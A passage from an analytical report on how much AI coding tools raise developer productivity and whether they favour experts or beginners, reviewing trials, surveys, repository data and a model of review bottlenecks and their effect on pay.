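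METR recruited people through GitHub, university and conference directories, social media and its staff's contacts. Only about 2% of those it emailed responded, and people who answer a long survey about AI tools may well use them more than most. The questions were also hard to answer. METR designed two of the value questions to produce roughly equivalent answers, but they did not.

Seven people reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Its own employees reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew how wrong developers had been in the first trial. But the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep their AI tools for that month, which suggests that they do value them. METR treats this as weak evidence,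 partly because it had to estimate the salaries.

The first trial took place around March 2025, so its results can be compared with the survey answers for that month. Developers in the trial thought AI had saved them 20% of their time, which means working 1.25 times as fast, close to the 1.3 times that survey respondents remembered. They actually worked 0.84 times as fast as they did without AI, so they had overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If survey respondents overestimated by the same factor in March 2026, the doubling they reported would really be a speed of about 1.3 times. That correction is based on 16 people using old tools, and the error may have shrunk as the savings grew and became easier to notice.

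### How much work the finished code represents

Researchers can also start from finished work and estimate how long it would have taken by hand. METR did this with 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each session. METR compared these estimates with the time the staff spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed a message.

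By this measure, AI made the seven people between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on the tasks they gave to Claude Code. The person with the largest gain ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the productivity gain. In most of the cases METR checked, the AI model's estimates of how long the work would take without AI were higher than people's own. One staff member would not have done three or four of eight pull requests without AI, and those made up about 47% of the estimated hours.

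The figures also leave out the rest of the working day. Someone who codes for four hours at four times the normal speed and spends four hours in meetings does in eight hours what used to take 20, a gain of 2.5 times. But if that person's old day was also half coding and half meetings, the work of that day now takes five hours instead of eight, a gain of only 1.6 times.

The research organisation Epoch AI applied a similar method to 41 core contributors to the public repository for OpenAI's Codex. Three AI models estimated how many hours an experienced engineer who knew the code would need to produce each merged pull request without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate and added up each contributor's hours for each day.

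| Quarter | Contributor-days | At least 12 hours of estimated work | At least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The share of days with more than 24 hours of estimated work rose from 2% to 8% in a year. The 2% was only two days out of 101, and almost all of the increase came in 2026. No engineer could produce that much in a day by hand, so either AI did much of the work or the estimates are too high. On a typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI also divided the hours for each pull request among the days on which its author saved changes, so several days' work saved all at once could be counted as one day's.

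Even accurate estimates would give only an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or found a simpler way to build it. These engineers are also unusual, since they were building a coding agent themselves.

Days with more than 24 hours of work were far from typical, even in this group. In spring 2026, only a quarter of the days reached 12 hours, and doubling an eight-hour day would mean producing 16. This doesn't rule out a doubling of coding speed, because a contributor may have spent only part of the day writing code for Codex.

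### Measurements from the second half of 2026

In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (July 2026), Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva studied Microsoft engineers who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that developers run by typing commands. They compared engineers who were using either tool in the second week of January with others who never used one, and followed both groups until the end of April.

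The engineers with agents merged 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain showed no clear sign of fading. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found no effect when they repeated the analysis with a false start date in October 2025, which makes it less likely that the two groups' merge rates were already diverging. Microsoft's engineers had used Copilot inside their editors for several years, so the 24% is in addition to any gains from older AI tools.

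The gain was larger in weeks of heavy use. In weeks when engineers used an agent on five or more days, they merged 50% more pull requests than in weeks when they didn't use one. But they may have used agents most when they had easy changes to make. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot. And merging more code is not the same as finishing more software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that developers with AI write much more code but don't release as much new software.

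More recent models may have increased the gain. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. They were randomly assigned to work with Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone had the same task and nobody had to work without AI, the pilot avoided the problem that spoiled the second trial, but it can't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

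If the 1.8-fold gain came on top of the 1.04-fold and 1.22-fold speedups from the late-2025 trial, developers would now work roughly twice as fast as they would without AI. This is the most direct argument for a doubling, but it holds only if ordinary work gained as much as the pilot task did. Participants could measure their progress on that task by timing the program, and models do best on work of that kind.

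Some evidence suggests that the gain does not carry over. On 12 June 2026, an American export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and developers who had used it in Claude Code mostly went back to Opus 4.8. An AI-generated article, Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), summarises a Harvard paper by Yining Hua that uses this interruption as a natural experiment. Developers got their work merged at almost the same rate as before. Starting to use an agent made far more difference than which model it ran on. However, Opus 4.8 is newer than the model in METR's pilot, and how much code gets merged also depends on how quickly colleagues can review it.

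METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that the company was making progress on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

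A company's rate of progress doesn't depend only on how fast its developers work. Progress can double because agents run experiments overnight, even if no engineer writes code any faster. Engineers can also become much faster while the company waits for computing power to test their ideas. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in August Anthropic itself had publicly described AI's effect on the speed of its research as large but short of a doubling.

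### Whose productivity has doubled

Results differ partly because researchers measure different things. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes. A typical study used five. They conclude that the assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support one simple answer for every setting.

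There is good evidence that developers who pick suitable jobs for agents, especially those who run several agents at once, can finish those jobs in less than half the time they would take by hand. Claims that the value of a developer's whole output has doubled rest mainly on self-reports. For experienced developers working on mature projects they know well, the trials measured at most a modest gain by late 2025. That estimate was probably too low, and the tools have improved since.

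How much an expert gains from AI also depends on how much of their time they spend coding. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a range of 9% to 61% for developers. At 61%, AI would have to make coding about 5.5 times as fast to halve the time needed for the same work. At 9%, even instant coding would make the developer only 1.1 times as fast overall. Anyone who codes for less than half the day cannot double their speed through faster coding alone. Senior developers, who spend much of their time on design and review, would need AI to speed up those tasks too, or to let them do more valuable work than before.

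## Whether coding tools help experts or beginners more

If AI made every developer twice as fast, an expert would still produce the same multiple of a beginner's output. Faster work can change the expert wage premium only if AI helps one group more than the other. When companies first tested autocomplete tools, beginners gained more. Most later research finds that experienced people get more out of AI, but in Microsoft's records from early 2026, coding agents raised output more for junior engineers than for mid-level ones.

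### The trials of autocomplete tools

Peng and colleagues published one of the first experiments in 2023. Developers with GitHub Copilot finished a small JavaScript task 55.8% faster than those without it, according to *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026). The task was well defined, so the result is a poor guide to work on a large program that many people have built over years.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied developers doing their ordinary work. Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers before their colleagues, between September 2022 and the end of 2023. Across 4,867 developers, those who used it completed 26% more pull requests a week. The standard error is about 10 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

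Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminders raised the share to 42.5%. Cui and colleagues therefore compared all developers who received the offer with all who did not, and attributed the difference to those who accepted. For example, if 40% of a group accept and the whole group's output rises by 10%, the users must have gained about 25%.

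Cui and colleagues found that less experienced developers were more likely to start using Copilot and gained more from it. They had hiring dates and job levels only for Microsoft's developers, so this finding comes from a single company, and they call it suggestive. Microsoft also ended its trial early because developers without Copilot had heard about such tools and wanted to use one.

An autocomplete tool supplies code that a developer might otherwise search for online. Beginners presumably have more to look up, so they may benefit more. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) cites a study that found a similar pattern among customer-support staff, in which AI raised productivity by 14% to 15% on average, but by 34% for novices.

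### What GitHub records showed by the end of 2024

Daniotti and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, studied the public records of 160,097 developers on GitHub and came to the opposite conclusion. They trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code so they could tell who was using AI. The human examples were mostly Python functions from 2018, before capable AI models existed. For the matching AI examples, one language model described each function in English and another wrote a new function from the description. Given one human and one AI function, the classifier ranks the AI one as more likely to be AI-written 96% of the time.

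By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions in the United States. Developers who had just joined GitHub used it for 37% of their code, and the most experienced used it for 27%.

Daniotti and colleagues compared each American developer's commits (saved changes to code) across quarters. When developers went from no AI to the 29% average, their commits rose by 3.6%. Senior developers accounted for all of this increase, with a rise of 6.2%, while early-career developers showed no statistically significant change. Senior developers using AI also tried more new combinations of libraries (ready-made packages of code), so they may have been moving into unfamiliar kinds of programming.

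Daniotti's statement that "beginners hardly benefit at all", in Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, is stronger than the evidence. Errors in detecting AI use push all the estimates towards zero, so the study could have missed a small benefit to beginners. Some benefits would also not appear in a count of commits. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models people who choose how much effort to put into a task. A beginner in such a model might use AI to finish the same work with less effort, without producing more. The result for senior developers also has a weakness, since they may have used more AI in quarters when they were busier anyway.

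The arrival of coding agents doesn't explain the difference from the Copilot trials. The GitHub records that Daniotti and colleagues used end in December 2024, and Cursor released its agent only that November, so nearly all the AI use they measured must have involved autocomplete tools and chatbots.

Code review may explain more of the difference in how much AI helps juniors at companies and newcomers to GitHub. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes. At a company, a reviewer can catch the mistakes a junior missed, so the junior's output rises, but some of the work moves to the reviewer. A newcomer to GitHub may have no reviewer.

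### Cursor's agent and the people who check its work

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago compared 24 organisations that were using Cursor with eight that were not. After Cursor made its agent the default way to generate code, the 24 merged 39% more pull requests a week than they otherwise would have, and they did not undo significantly more of them in the following six months. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* describes the study in detail.

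Eight organisations are a small comparison group, and an average for whole organisations can't show which developers gained. Cursor's president wrote that there was not yet a single definitive measure of AI's economic effect on software engineering, according to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025).

Sarkar compared how often workers with different levels of experience accepted code from Cursor's AI. An additional 6.6 years of work experience was associated with a 6% higher acceptance rate for the agent's code, while less experienced workers accepted more of the autocomplete suggestions. This is the best evidence that the type of tool matters, because both results come from users of the same product.

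With each additional 6.6 years of experience, developers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to have the agent plan before writing any code, and 0.8 points less likely to ask it to explain code. Developers who planned first accepted more of what the agent wrote, perhaps because planning lets them catch misunderstandings while they are still easy to fix.

People may accept code because it is good or because they can't see what is wrong with it. Designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, but they probably weren't better at judging it. They may have asked for simpler things. Either way, a high acceptance rate is weak evidence that someone benefits from the tool.

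In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) studied how carefully people check agents' work. They examined 9,427 pull requests that developers made with agents in open-source projects up to August 2025. They ranked developers by how much of their project's work they had written or reviewed, and called the top fifth core developers and the rest peripheral.

| | Core developers | Peripheral developers |
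|---|---|---|
| Agent pull requests accepted | 72.8% | 72.3% |
| Accepted ones that developers edited first | 28.3% | 23.5% |
| Merged without any automatic checks | 11.2% | 19.1% |
| Merged with all checks passed | 51.2% | 43.1% |

Peripheral developers got agents' work accepted as often as core developers did, but with less checking. Counting merged pull requests would therefore score the two groups' work equally, and may overstate what less experienced people gain. Core developers also delegated less bug fixing to agents than peripheral developers did, and about 43% of their accepted agent pull requests were for tests and documentation.

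### How Anthropic rated expertise and success

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) has by far the most data on how expertise affects work with an agent. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. To protect privacy, Claude read the transcripts and classified each session, and the researchers saw only totals for groups of users.

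Claude rated each person's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. The rating applies to the task, not the person's career, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a novice. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if they know exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must enforce and notice when it gets an unusual case wrong.

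Claude also judged whether people achieved their goals. To count as a "verified success", a session also needed at least one piece of firm evidence in its transcript, such as a passed test, a commit that matched the request or the user's explicit confirmation. Many useful sessions leave no such evidence, so a verified success rate of 30% does not mean that the other 70% failed.

People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do the work, such as which files to change and what code to write. In a typical session, the person gave about four instructions, and Claude took around ten actions in response to each.

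Each instruction from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while each one from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of this gap arises because experts and novices do different work. When Anthropic controls for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the model, each step up the expertise scale brings 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that amounts to about 1.4 times as many actions and 1.6 times as much output, compared with 2.4 and 5.3 times in the raw figures.

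### Whether agents reward mastery or spread competence

Expertise also went with more success, but most of the difference lay at the bottom of the scale. These figures compare sessions on similar tasks by similar kinds of users:

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediates to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
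| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

The lowest and highest rates of verified success differ by 18 percentage points, and at least 13 of those points are gained by the intermediate level of expertise. Someone with a working grasp of the problem therefore gets nearly as much out of the agent as someone who has mastered it. If pay followed these success rates, competent people would earn much more than novices, but experts would earn only a little more than competent people.

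A programming background mattered less than understanding the problem. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, and everyone else did 29% of the time. The two groups were one percentage point apart on the looser measure of at least partial success. All ten of the largest occupational groups came within seven points of software workers, and managers did slightly better. Anthropic suggests that managers' practice in directing people may help them direct an agent. Managers may also be more likely to confirm they got what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success.

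This somewhat supports the prediction that lawyers will build their own software instead of hiring programmers. But the comparison between occupations doesn't adjust for difficulty, and a lawyer's script for finding missing clauses in contracts is probably easier to get right than most of what a software engineer attempts. People outside software who choose to use Claude Code are also unlikely to be typical of their professions.

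The small gap between intermediates and experts may understate the value of expertise. Anthropic compared sessions with about the same estimated value, which makes the comparison fairer but leaves out one of the main reasons companies pay for experts. An expert may earn more by taking on problems that an intermediate would never attempt. Among sessions that ran into trouble, the estimated value of the work roughly doubled from the bottom of the expertise scale to the top. Agents could therefore make more people competent at ordinary tasks while experts keep their advantage on the hardest ones.

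Success rates also can't show who gained most, because Anthropic doesn't know how people would have done without Claude. Suppose novices would finish 2% of these tasks on their own and 15% with Claude, while experts would finish 25% on their own and 33% with Claude. Experts would still succeed more than twice as often with Claude, but novices would have gained 13 percentage points and experts only eight.

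Another problem with the ratings is that they all come from a model's reading of the same transcript. When a session goes well, Claude has fewer of the user's misunderstandings to correct, so the user may look more expert. This could explain some of the link between expertise and success. In Anthropic's checks, the ratings agreed with a stronger model's in most sessions, but both models could make this mistake.

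Anthropic also sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that the tool amplifies people's knowledge rather than replacing it. The study has no data on whether anyone used the code afterwards or whether it was worth anything. It also leaves out automated uses in which nobody gives instructions along the way. Agents are most likely to replace a person's judgement in those uses, so the sample may overstate how much people still contribute.

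Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that today's productivity gains come mainly from experts who developed their judgement before AI existed, and may not outlast them. Anthropic's results offer some reassurance, because a working grasp of a subject should take less time to gain than deep mastery. But even a working grasp takes practice, and firms still need someone who can solve the problems that require more.

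### Who took up agents at Microsoft, and who gained

Microsoft's rollout of agents in early 2026 avoids some of these problems, because the company knew which engineers could have used an agent and which did. Murphy-Hill and colleagues, who found that adopters merged 24% more pull requests, also studied who tried Copilot CLI. Engineers in the two most junior grades had 13% to 14% lower odds of trying it than mid-level engineers, while those one grade above mid-level had about 22% higher odds. Managers' odds of trying it were no different from those of mid-level engineers. Senior engineers were no more likely than mid-level ones to keep using it after trying it.

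Three years earlier, less experienced developers at the same company had been quicker to adopt autocomplete. One reason for the change may be that someone has to specify an agent's job and judge the result. A developer in Microsoft's survey said agents especially suit experienced developers, who can break work into smaller pieces and review the output. Others worried that juniors would not learn to recognise poor code.

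Colleagues' use of Copilot CLI predicted whether an engineer would try it better than seniority did. If more than a quarter of the engineers under the same second-level manager had recently used it, an engineer's odds of trying it were more than three times as high as if none had. The odds were 82% higher if the engineer's direct manager used it. This may be because people copy their colleagues or because people with similar tastes work on the same teams, but the study can't separate the two explanations.

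The output figures showed the opposite pattern. Mid-level engineers merged about 21% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they did not use one. Junior engineers and senior managers had larger gains. Gains were also larger for people with short or very long service at Microsoft than for those in between. People in their first year gained the most, but they were still learning the job and would have sped up anyway.

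A large percentage gain can be small in absolute terms. Suppose a junior engineer merges two pull requests a week and gains 30%, while a mid-level colleague merges four and gains 21%. The junior now merges 2.6 and the colleague 4.84. The junior's output rises from 50% to 54% of the colleague's, but the difference between them grows from 2 to 2.24 pull requests a week. Senior managers often write little code, so a few more pull requests can also be a large percentage increase for them.

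Murphy-Hill and colleagues can't tell whether the groups differ because of what agents do for them or because they work on different things. The figures also don't include the time reviewers spent on the additional pull requests.

### Why the studies disagree

Researchers have studied different tools and, just as importantly, have meant different things by "experienced".

| Study | Tools | Meaning of "experienced" | Who did better |
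|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Autocomplete | Years at Microsoft, or job level | Less experienced, in pull requests |
| Daniotti and colleagues | Any AI up to 2024 | Years on GitHub | More experienced, in commits |
| Sarkar's Cursor study | Agent | Years of work | More experienced, in code accepted |
| Anthropic | Agent | Grasp of the task, as rated by Claude | Experts, but only slightly ahead of intermediates, in verified success |
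| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Agents | Job level, or years at Microsoft | Juniors and senior managers, in pull requests |

The type of tool accounts for part of the disagreement. An autocomplete tool helps with typing and remembering code, which beginners find hard. An agent does nearly all of that and leaves the person to decide what to ask for and whether the answer is right. Sarkar's results and the change in who adopts new tools at Microsoft both fit this explanation. But it can't explain why experienced developers on GitHub were already ahead before agents were common, or why juniors at Microsoft gained more from agents in 2026.

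The difficulty of the work matters too. On a small task with clear limits, AI can supply most of what a beginner lacks. It has less to offer people who already know a complicated program well, such as the developers whom AI slowed down in the early-2025 trial by Becker and colleagues. Tasks also change as models improve. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* (Melas-Kyriazi, Cursor) reports on a later study of 500 companies, conducted with Sarkar, which found that better models increased developers' demand for AI. In Anthropic's data, the estimated value of the average session rose by 27% in seven months. If experts move on to harder problems as soon as the tools allow, their success rate may barely rise even though their work has become more valuable.

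The same person can also be a beginner in one study and an expert in another. The accountant in Anthropic's example would count as a beginner in Daniotti and colleagues' study, and a developer with 20 years in the industry could count as peripheral to an open-source project they joined last month. "Experienced" can also mean having practice with the tool. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) cites evidence that long-time Claude users succeed substantially more often than newcomers.

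Experience with coding agents and experience with a particular system affect pay differently. Someone can learn to use a coding agent well in months, so an advantage based on that skill should shrink as other people catch up. Learning how a bank's payment system works, and which of its odd rules exist for a reason, takes years and is hard to do outside the bank. If this knowledge is what makes agents useful, the experts who have it can stay scarce long after everyone has learned to use the tools.

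## Why more code has not meant as much more software

Developers who start using AI tools write far more code but release only a little more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured this gap for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using data from 2022 to early 2026. They attribute it to people still having to review, combine and publish what AI writes. If that work limits how much software is released, the experts who do it should be worth more to employers than before.

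### How the gains shrink on the way to a release

Demirer and colleagues compare three generations of tools: autocomplete, interactive coding agents and autonomous coding agents. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code, work while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, such as the remote version of OpenAI's Codex, work on a task unsupervised and then submit a pull request. The table shows the increase in developers' weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after they adopted each kind of tool.

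| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | about +30% |

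Demirer and colleagues round the running total for commits to 40%, 140% and 180%. These totals add up separate estimates, since nobody followed one group of developers through all three generations. The 30% for releases leaves out anything autonomous agents contributed, because they cannot publish releases themselves.

A release is a numbered version of a program that its makers publish for others to use. For each developer and each week, Demirer and colleagues counted how many of the projects the developer had worked on in the past 12 weeks published a release. A release with twice as many new features still counts as one, so the measure could miss some of what AI adds.

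To estimate what developers would have done without the tools, Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who never adopted any of them, using that developer's activity from exactly one year earlier. Because people often try a new tool at the start of a busy spell, the matched developer had to have submitted a pull request on the same calendar date, or in the same week for some tools. Among those who qualified, they chose the one whose number of commits over the previous 11 weeks was closest to the adopter's.

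The comparison uses data from a year earlier because many developers who seemed not to use AI in 2025 were probably using it privately, and those who did avoid it may have been less active. But any other change on GitHub between the two years can then look like an effect of AI.

### Whether the tools caused the gains

Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription) and Docker (a program that packages software with everything it needs to run). Adopters of both made many more commits at first. The effect of GitHub Pro faded until it was statistically indistinguishable from zero, while Docker's settled at 23%. Docker may really make developers more productive, but even if its whole effect came from people adopting tools when they were busy, subtracting it would still leave an 86% gain in commits from interactive agents.

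The same subtraction weakens the result for releases more. Releases rose by 12% among Docker adopters, slightly more than among autocomplete users, and subtracting those 12 points from the gain for interactive agents leaves only about 8%. The release gain also varied a lot between agents. It was 29% for Claude Code but close to zero for GitHub's interactive agent and for the interactive use of Codex.

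All these figures are averages of individual percentage changes, so people who code very little count as much as people who code all day. If one developer goes from one commit to two and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises only 11%. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. In a finer breakdown that used a different calculation, the most active tenth gained only 12%. Developers who had released most often before adopting an agent did not release measurably more afterwards. The total amount of software has therefore probably grown by less than the average developer's output.

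The study covers only public projects, so it leaves out software that companies build for their own use. It also covers nothing after March 2026. Among people who adopted Claude Code soon after its launch, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and newer models may have increased it further.

### More new apps, but no more use of them

App stores offer a check on these results because they record both how many apps are published and how many are used. Developers were adding 30,000 to 50,000 apps a month to Apple's App Store before spring 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New apps on Google Play fell over a long period to about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. There was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

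Demirer and colleagues then estimated the total use of each month's new apps over their first three months from downloads or, for Apple, ratings. Use did not rise in any of the stores. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

The additional apps may be worse, perhaps because AI lets people publish things they would once have abandoned. Or they may be just as good but harder to find among so many others. If poor quality is the problem, people who can test and improve an app become more valuable. If the problem is that good apps are hard to find, more reviewers would not help, and the scarce people would be those who can find an audience or predict what it wants.

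Demirer and colleagues conclude that the additional apps have brought consumers little benefit. That conclusion seems too strong for apps people build for themselves. A program that saves its only user an hour a week is worth having, even if it never gets a rating.

### A model of the review bottleneck

To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues model software as passing through six layers, which are the six rows of the table above. Each layer combines the output of the layer below with more work, such as reviewing changes or fitting them together. If the amount of code doubles but the amount of reviewing doesn't, the number of finished pull requests less than doubles. The output of a layer is multiplied by

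[θA<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − θ)]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

A is the factor by which AI has multiplied the output of the layer below. The weight θ measures how much a layer depends on that output. Before AI, 1% more output from below would have raised the layer's own output by θ%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more output from below can replace human effort at the layer, and ρ is σ rewritten to suit the formula. The formula holds human effort at the layer constant.

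Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. In this example, A is 2.8, to match the 180% rise in commits, and θ is set to 0.5 for illustration. Then 2.8<sup>−3</sup> is about 0.046, the bracket comes to 0.523, and 0.523<sup>−1/3</sup> is about 1.24. So 180% more commits produce only 24% more output at the next layer. With unlimited commits, the first term disappears and output is multiplied by 0.5<sup>−1/3</sup>, or about 1.26. That 26% gain is only two percentage points higher because review is the constraint.

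The gain depends heavily on θ. Demirer and colleagues estimate θ at 0.75, and at that value the same 180% produces a gain of 52%, with a ceiling of 59%.

They estimated both numbers from autocomplete alone. Autocomplete helps only with writing lines of code, so any gain higher up must have passed through the layers in between. The next table starts from the 228% rise in lines and applies the formula to each higher layer in turn, with θ at 0.75 and σ at 0.25.

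| Weekly output | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, from the formula | Docker, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | starting point | +183% |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +68% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +23% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +22% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +13% | +4% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +12% |

The formula fits autocomplete well, but gains also shrink in much the same way for developers who adopt Docker, which writes no code. Part of the pattern may therefore occur whenever developers start a burst of new work, with or without AI. The low estimate of σ also depends heavily on the steep drop from lines to files, and lines of code are the least reliable of the six measures. It is reasonable to believe that code and review are complements, but 0.25 is a rough estimate of how strongly.

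Interactive agents raised output by more than the formula predicts at every layer. Releases rose by 20%, compared with the 9% or so expected if agents helped only with writing lines of code. Demirer and colleagues think agents also help with later stages, for instance by summarising changes for a reviewer. Autonomous agents prepare whole pull requests, which may be why they raised pull requests by twice as much as commits. Help at a late stage has fewer bottlenecks after it, so even a modest improvement there can add more to finished software than a large improvement in writing code.

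### What the bottleneck would do to pay

The model can also illustrate what happens to the value of a reviewer's time, though the calculation doesn't estimate anyone's pay. Suppose reviewed code goes straight to customers, all firms have the same tools and the number of review hours is fixed.

In this model, the output gained from one more hour of review (its marginal product) is proportional to (output ÷ review hours)<sup>1/σ</sup>. If output rises by a factor of 1.24 and review hours don't change, the marginal product of review rises by a factor of 1.24<sup>4</sup>, or about 2.4. The marginal product of an hour spent writing code falls by about 89%, even though the writer produces 2.8 times as much code in that hour, because there is already more code than reviewers can handle.

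More software also means a lower price. With an elasticity of demand of e, the price is multiplied by 1.24<sup>−1/e</sup>, so the value of an hour of review is multiplied by

1.24<sup>(1/σ − 1/e)</sup>

This is greater than one only if e is greater than σ. With σ at 0.25, reviewers gain as long as a 1% fall in the price of software raises purchases by more than 0.25%, a condition that is very easily met. The worked example near the start is the extreme case in which σ is zero, because every feature needed exactly 40 hours of expert work, however much code there was. That is why experts' pay rose there at both elasticities.

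The weak point of this argument is that it assumes review hours are fixed. On most teams the same people write and review code, and they can shift time between the two. Suppose all developers are equally good at both and used to divide their time evenly. After A rises to 2.8, they would produce the most by spending 68% of their time on review. Output would then rise by 52% instead of 24%, but an hour of review would be worth no more than an hour of writing.

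| Elasticity of demand | Value of an hour of review if only existing reviewers can do it | Value if every developer can do it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −19% | −81% |
| 0.3 | +16% | −62% |
| 1 | +91% | no change |
| 1.5 | +106% | +15% |

When everyone can review code, developers gain only if the elasticity is above one. A bottleneck in review therefore raises the expert wage premium only if people who write code can't easily learn to judge it. Where learning that takes years, as with a bank's payment system, reviewers are closer to the middle column.

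AI can also make reviewers faster, in which case their pay depends on demand, as in the worked example. If AI doubles how much code existing reviewers can check in an hour, and nobody else can do their job, the value of their time still rises by 93% at a demand elasticity of 1.5 but falls by 78% at 0.3.

### How much checking AI-written code needs

In Demirer and colleagues' model, AI output has no value until a person has reviewed it, unless AI becomes good enough to need no review. Code from the agents of 2024 and early 2025 was far from good enough for that. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 807 open-source projects that started using Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. The study identified adopters by the files that configure Cursor's agent, and followed the projects until August 2025.

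In the first month, the adopting projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely faults rose by 30%, and a measure of how hard the code is to understand rose by 41%. Both increases lasted. He et al. also found that projects slowed down after such problems built up.

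Some of the early surge may be the same burst of activity that Demirer and colleagues saw among new Docker users. The warnings are only a rough guide to quality, since some are false alarms and bigger programs tend to produce more warnings. But the difficulty of the code still rose after He and colleagues adjusted for how fast each project was growing. Half of the adopting projects had three contributors or fewer, so many probably had nobody whose main job was review.

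This is evidence that experts become scarcer, because cheap code creates work for people who can keep a program understandable. But the evidence is a year old. Demirer and colleagues found that gains from later agents lasted at least 30 weeks, although they measured individual developers rather than whole projects.

A mathematical proof can replace the reviewer for some kinds of checking. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it found. A computer can check every step of such a proof, so nobody has to trust Claude or read its code. Writing these proofs used to be some of the most expert work in software. Specialists needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating-system kernel, seL4.

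As a result, people who write such proofs by hand have become much less scarce. But a proof covers only the property someone chose to state. It can show that a program never crashes with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size, but not that customers want the program. It can show that the program charges them the right amount only if someone has first written down exactly what that amount is. Cheap proofs should therefore reduce the value of checking code against a precise rule and raise the value of knowing which rules matter.

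### How well AI judges what is worth doing

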